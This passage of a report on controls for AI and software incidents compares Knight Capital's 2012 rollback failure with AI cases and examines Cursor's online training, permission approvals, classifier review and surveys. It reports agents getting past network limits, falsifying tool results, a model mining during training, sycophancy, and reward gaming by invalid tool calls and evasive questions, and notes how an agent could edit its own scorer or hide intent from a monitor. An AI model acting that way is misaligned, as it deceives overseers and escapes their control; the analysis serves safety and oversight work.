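Knight Capital's failure in 2012 is one of the best-documented cases of a rollback going wrong, though it did not involve machine learning. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. An order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after a software update.

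Knight introduced the new trading program in stages, on a few of its eight servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new program reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked whether the function had bought or sold enough shares, and had not retested the function. On the seven updated servers the setting started the new program, but on the eighth it started the old function, which no longer stopped when it had traded enough shares.

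The firm had a warning on the morning of 1 August. In the 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the market opened, the eighth server turned a small number of customer orders into a very large number of trades.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up, but their monitoring tool had no automatic alarm and did not show the limits that applied. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. One account where positions were building up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

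While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the setting, so they now activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting all eight servers would have been safer than restoring old software to handle new inputs. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

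Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software, limited its financial risk and responded to incidents.

The order also describes an earlier loss of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, after a Knight trading desk mistakenly kept using test data when the market opened. Knight changed the system involved and added a check for test data, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Similarly, staff doing its compliance review listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order system itself failed. An organisation that works through a safety checklist could make the same mistake.

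### Comparing the cases by control

| Control | ROME | OpenAI and Hugging Face | GPT-4o | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier or release check | Sandboxes; some traffic got out | Network limits; agents got past them in May and July | Tests and a small user trial; the update passed | Staged release; one server missed |
| First warning | Firewall alert | A team's sighting in late May | Testers' doubts | 97 automated emails |
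| Response to that warning | Treated as an ordinary security problem | Response leaders in July did not know of it | OpenAI launched the update | Nobody acted |
| Stop | None described | Began 5 hours 34 minutes after the 19 July alert | New instructions about two days after full release | No procedure; orders continued for 45 minutes |
| Rollback or repair | New safety training | Server rebuilt; agents online again within two days | Old version restored in about 24 hours | Made the losses worse |

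In both OpenAI incidents and at Knight Capital, a warning came before the worst of the harm. A rule telling staff how to respond to that warning, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, would have helped more than earlier detection. An equivalent rule for releases would delay the launch until someone has investigated any unexplained doubt from a tester.

The early warnings also came from outside the measures the systems were meant to improve. ROME's reward did not reveal the mining, and approval from ChatGPT's users did not reveal the sycophancy. This supports keeping some monitors separate from the training loop and its scorer, so that training cannot teach the model to satisfy them. But a separate monitor can still fail. OpenAI's security tool led to no reported response between 8 and 19 July, while agents had internet access.

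Rollback worked best for GPT-4o, where staff restored a complete version that had recently served the same users. Knight restored old software but kept sending it the inputs that activated its faulty part. OpenAI rebuilt its server but let similar agents use it again. Before restarting, a team therefore needs to check the inputs, the surrounding services and the models, as well as the repaired component.

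### Who wrote the reports

The companies responsible wrote the main accounts of the first three cases. They have the best access to the evidence, but they also choose what to publish. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's technical report left out the exact instructions given to the agents. Hugging Face's own report included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text. Even OpenAI's two accounts from the same day differ in tone, with some early signals that "could have" led to an earlier response according to the technical report but "should have" according to the shorter post.

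Organisations can also improve on their first account of an incident. The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) welcomed the second as much more detailed and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Anyone who drew lessons from only the first post would have missed most of the release process.

Outside investigators can correct some of these problems, but how much they can correct depends on their access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They therefore did not assess the decision of 27 June, which matters most for judging OpenAI's controls.

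OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future investigations influenced some of their drafting decisions. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for much of the analysis because people could not read so much material in the time available.

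Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all were small tests. OpenAI's account does not include this finding. OpenAI says that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions affected the logs that its scorers and monitors receive. The two statements may refer to different records, and comparing the transcripts with a separately kept log could help settle this.

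The SEC had legal powers to investigate Knight, and its order contains much more information about missing controls than the companies' own reports do. But the order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. No comparable public order exists for the three AI cases.

Better reports would still leave out most of what an organisation needs to know about its controls. Incidents become public only if someone detects and discloses them, so a laboratory without a firewall like Alibaba's might have had the same problem and never known. Organisations also rarely publish a report when a release gate stops a harmful update. Readers therefore cannot tell from these four failures how often sandboxes, release tests or rollbacks work.

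Incident reports also cannot show how often a warning like those at OpenAI or Knight turns out to be harmless. If a company has 200 severe alerts a year and two are real, pausing for 30 minutes after each would take 100 hours, which may be worthwhile. With 20,000 alerts, the same rule would be unworkable. To judge whether such a rule is worthwhile, an organisation has to record every alert, what staff decided and what they later found, including when nothing was wrong.

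## What deployed products and surveys of organisations show

Some evidence about controls comes from ordinary use. Cursor has described how it retrains coding models on its customers' reactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how people approve their coding agents' actions, and several 2026 surveys covered the controls organisations have. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

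### Models that change several times a day

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

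0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does better by showing nothing whenever *p* is below 25%. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

The method works only with suggestions from the version being trained, so each update has to reach users before the next can start. In 2025 a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Release is therefore part of training, which conflicts with the staged release recommended in other designs. If Cursor held each version in a small canary release for two days, the next update would have to wait or use only a fraction of the data.

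*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs the updated model through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

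Training also rewarded two behaviours that Cursor did not want. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the code the model wrote, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. A reviewer who read one such reply would probably see no fault, because asking is often the right thing to do. Through monitoring, staff noticed that the model was making edits less often, and they changed the reward.

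Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, and that each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a useful bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer's users typically react within an hour, and a security hole found three months later would bring no penalty at the time. Insecure code can also stay in a project as long as good code does. Users may even like a faulty model, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

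Composer is only partly a self-training loop. The model produces the attempts it learns from, but customers set the tasks and supply the feedback. Cursor's staff design the reward, choose the tests and repair both when they find a problem. Jackson and colleagues don't mention a safety test, a person who approves each checkpoint or a rollback procedure, though Cursor may have all three. They also don't explain what counts as a significant regression. This matters because, at five hours a round, Cursor could test twenty candidates in about four days, and the more it tests, the more likely it is that a useless one passes by luck.

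Other accounts describe slower checks by people. Before Composer's first release, the practical standard was a checkpoint that Cursor's own developers would choose to use every day (AI Engineer, 2025). Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that staff found a newly trained coding model thought too long and checked its own work excessively, even though its benchmark results were improving. GitHub also uses reinforcement learning to train its model for suggesting edits, but describes several major updates since launch, not several a day.

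### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported 97%.

Even this figure leaves out many actions, because users had found ways to avoid being asked. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had similarly allowed every command beginning with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,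 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

People also require approval less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share was over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

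Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more cautious reading of the same figures, saying that these users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's interpretation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this is ordinary quality supervision, which shows that people are present but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

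### What a 97% acceptance rate proves

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects those ten, and twenty others for ordinary reasons, accepts 97%. A reviewer who rejects thirty at random has the same acceptance rate but catches, on average, only 0.3 of the dangerous requests. High acceptance rates also occur where fatigue is not a factor, as with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

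Anthropic compares the 97% with users' response to plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests that users read plans more carefully, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

To measure attention, someone has to plant requests that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic paid for such a study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The results were:

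| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic now uses an AI model, the classifier, to review actions. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so having a tired person check after it would have helped very little. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

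The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command while working through routine ones. The 13.6% figure may not hold outside the study, because the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic review was better.

### Letting a second model approve

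Anthropic launched this automatic review, called auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. A classifier reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check re-examines them. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

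On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user.

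Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside and went ahead. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so a person had three decisions to make instead of 720. The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review offers no guarantee, and that a model hiding its intentions could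 make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox.

Both designs let an agent edit files in its own working folder without review at the time. This gap is particularly relevant to self-training loops. If the project is the agent's own harness and the scorer is in the same folder, the agent could change the scorer without asking anyone. The same edit outside that folder would at least trigger a review.

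Companies that use these tools still have people review some of the work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. The self-driving company Nuro has a setup close to a self-training loop, in which research agents try to raise evaluation scores overnight and people review the finished code changes in the morning instead of reviewing each command.

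### Surveys of organisations

The most independent of the 2026 surveys is from ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security staff, which polled more than 3,400 people in those fields (ISACA, 2026). ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits if readers feel unprepared, but it is not promoting a particular control.

The other surveys come from companies that sell related products. *Two thirds of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope* (Khumalo, 2026) reports a survey by Cequence Security, a security vendor, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates of 202 technology and security leaders. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling data, covers 459 security, compliance and technology staff in its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). Okta,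 which sells software for managing identities and access, covers security chiefs in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (University of Georgia) reports a survey by Sinch, a communications platform, of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries.

| What respondents reported on | Answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all agents | 53% have an automated central list, 18% a manual one and 28% only a partial view | Cequence |
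| Access given to new agents | 33% give only what the task needs; 38% give broad access and review it periodically | Cequence |
| Technical limits on an agent's tasks and data | 26% have them | Kiteworks |
| Human approval | 36% say people approve most AI actions beforehand; 20% don't know how people oversee AI decisions | ISACA |
| Time needed to halt an AI system after a security incident | 32% say up to an hour, 7% say longer and 56% don't know | ISACA |
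| Cutting off an agent's access within minutes | 26% can | Okta |
| Ending a misbehaving agent | 30% have a formal, documented capability; 21% have an automated one | Kiteworks |
| Withdrawing an agent after release | 74% have rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent | Sinch |

None of these results is about self-training loops. Kiteworks scored organisations on 19 AI controls, none of which covers training on a model's own output or testing a candidate update. An organisation could have all 19 and still let an untested model generate the next round's training data. Many respondents probably use models that another company trains, so they could not inspect the training process or restore old weights themselves.

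The headline figures are easy to misread. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* repeats Cequence's finding that 47% of organisations cannot reliably list their agents, but that figure includes organisations with a manual list. A manual list may be adequate for a company with five agents, though not for one whose agents create others. ISACA's 56% figure shows that many auditors and security staff don't know how long a shutdown would take, but a colleague who runs the system might. Their not knowing is still worrying, because they may have to respond to an incident.

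Kiteworks' figures are the least consistent. Its report describes 79% of organisations as having no automated means of ending a misbehaving agent, while Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) describes the same 79% as lacking a *tested* kill switch. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* repeated the second version. Kiteworks' full report also gives 44% as the share of organisations that include AI systems in their data inventories, but its summary gives 44% as the share that do not. Kiteworks points out that more respondents claimed to forward AI access logs (33%) than to produce any (29%), which is impossible if everyone understood the questions in the same way.

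Okta's figure is the closest evidence on stopping one agent without stopping the others, since an organisation can revoke one agent's access separately. It doesn't show whether the other agents would keep working. In Cequence's survey, reported by TechInformed, 32% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% could detect it within hours but had to contain it by hand.

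The evidence on restoring an earlier version is weaker still. Sinch's 74% combines rollback with shutdown, so it does not show how many organisations had a working older version to return to. The figure was higher, at 81%, among those with the most mature governance. They may have had more failures, more agents or better detection, so a high rollback rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. More usefully, Kiteworks reports that 74% of organisations cannot log which version of a model produced a given output, which means they cannot trace what a faulty version produced.

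### Why a control on paper may not work in use

These records support the checklists' emphasis on monitoring, which is how Cursor found the falling rate of edits. The surveys also support the emphasis on testing the shutdown plan, because few organisations seem to do it. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In the same poll, 39% did not know whether such a process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*.

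Recommendations and practice differ most clearly on human approval. Shao and colleagues' checklist would require it for file writes and calls to other programs, and Claude Code started with roughly the same rule. Users approved nearly everything or turned the requests off, and Anthropic then gave most of the decisions to a model. An auditor who checked only whether the product had an approval step would have found one at every stage. This supports reserving human approval for rarer and more serious actions, as the checklist in the 2025 survey of self-evolving agents does.

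Organisations also don't always enforce their rules. In Cequence's survey, 54.5% of organisations required a separate identity for every agent and enforced this, while another 32.2% required it but did not enforce it consistently, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Both groups could report on a checklist that they have the rule, but an organisation in the second group might find during an incident that several agents share one credential.

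A person can carefully judge one release candidate a month, but a loop like Composer's can produce about 150 in that time. If someone had to approve each one, this would probably become as routine as approving permission requests. An organisation could check for this using the method from Anthropic's study, occasionally placing a candidate with a known, serious fault among the real ones and recording whether the approver rejects it.
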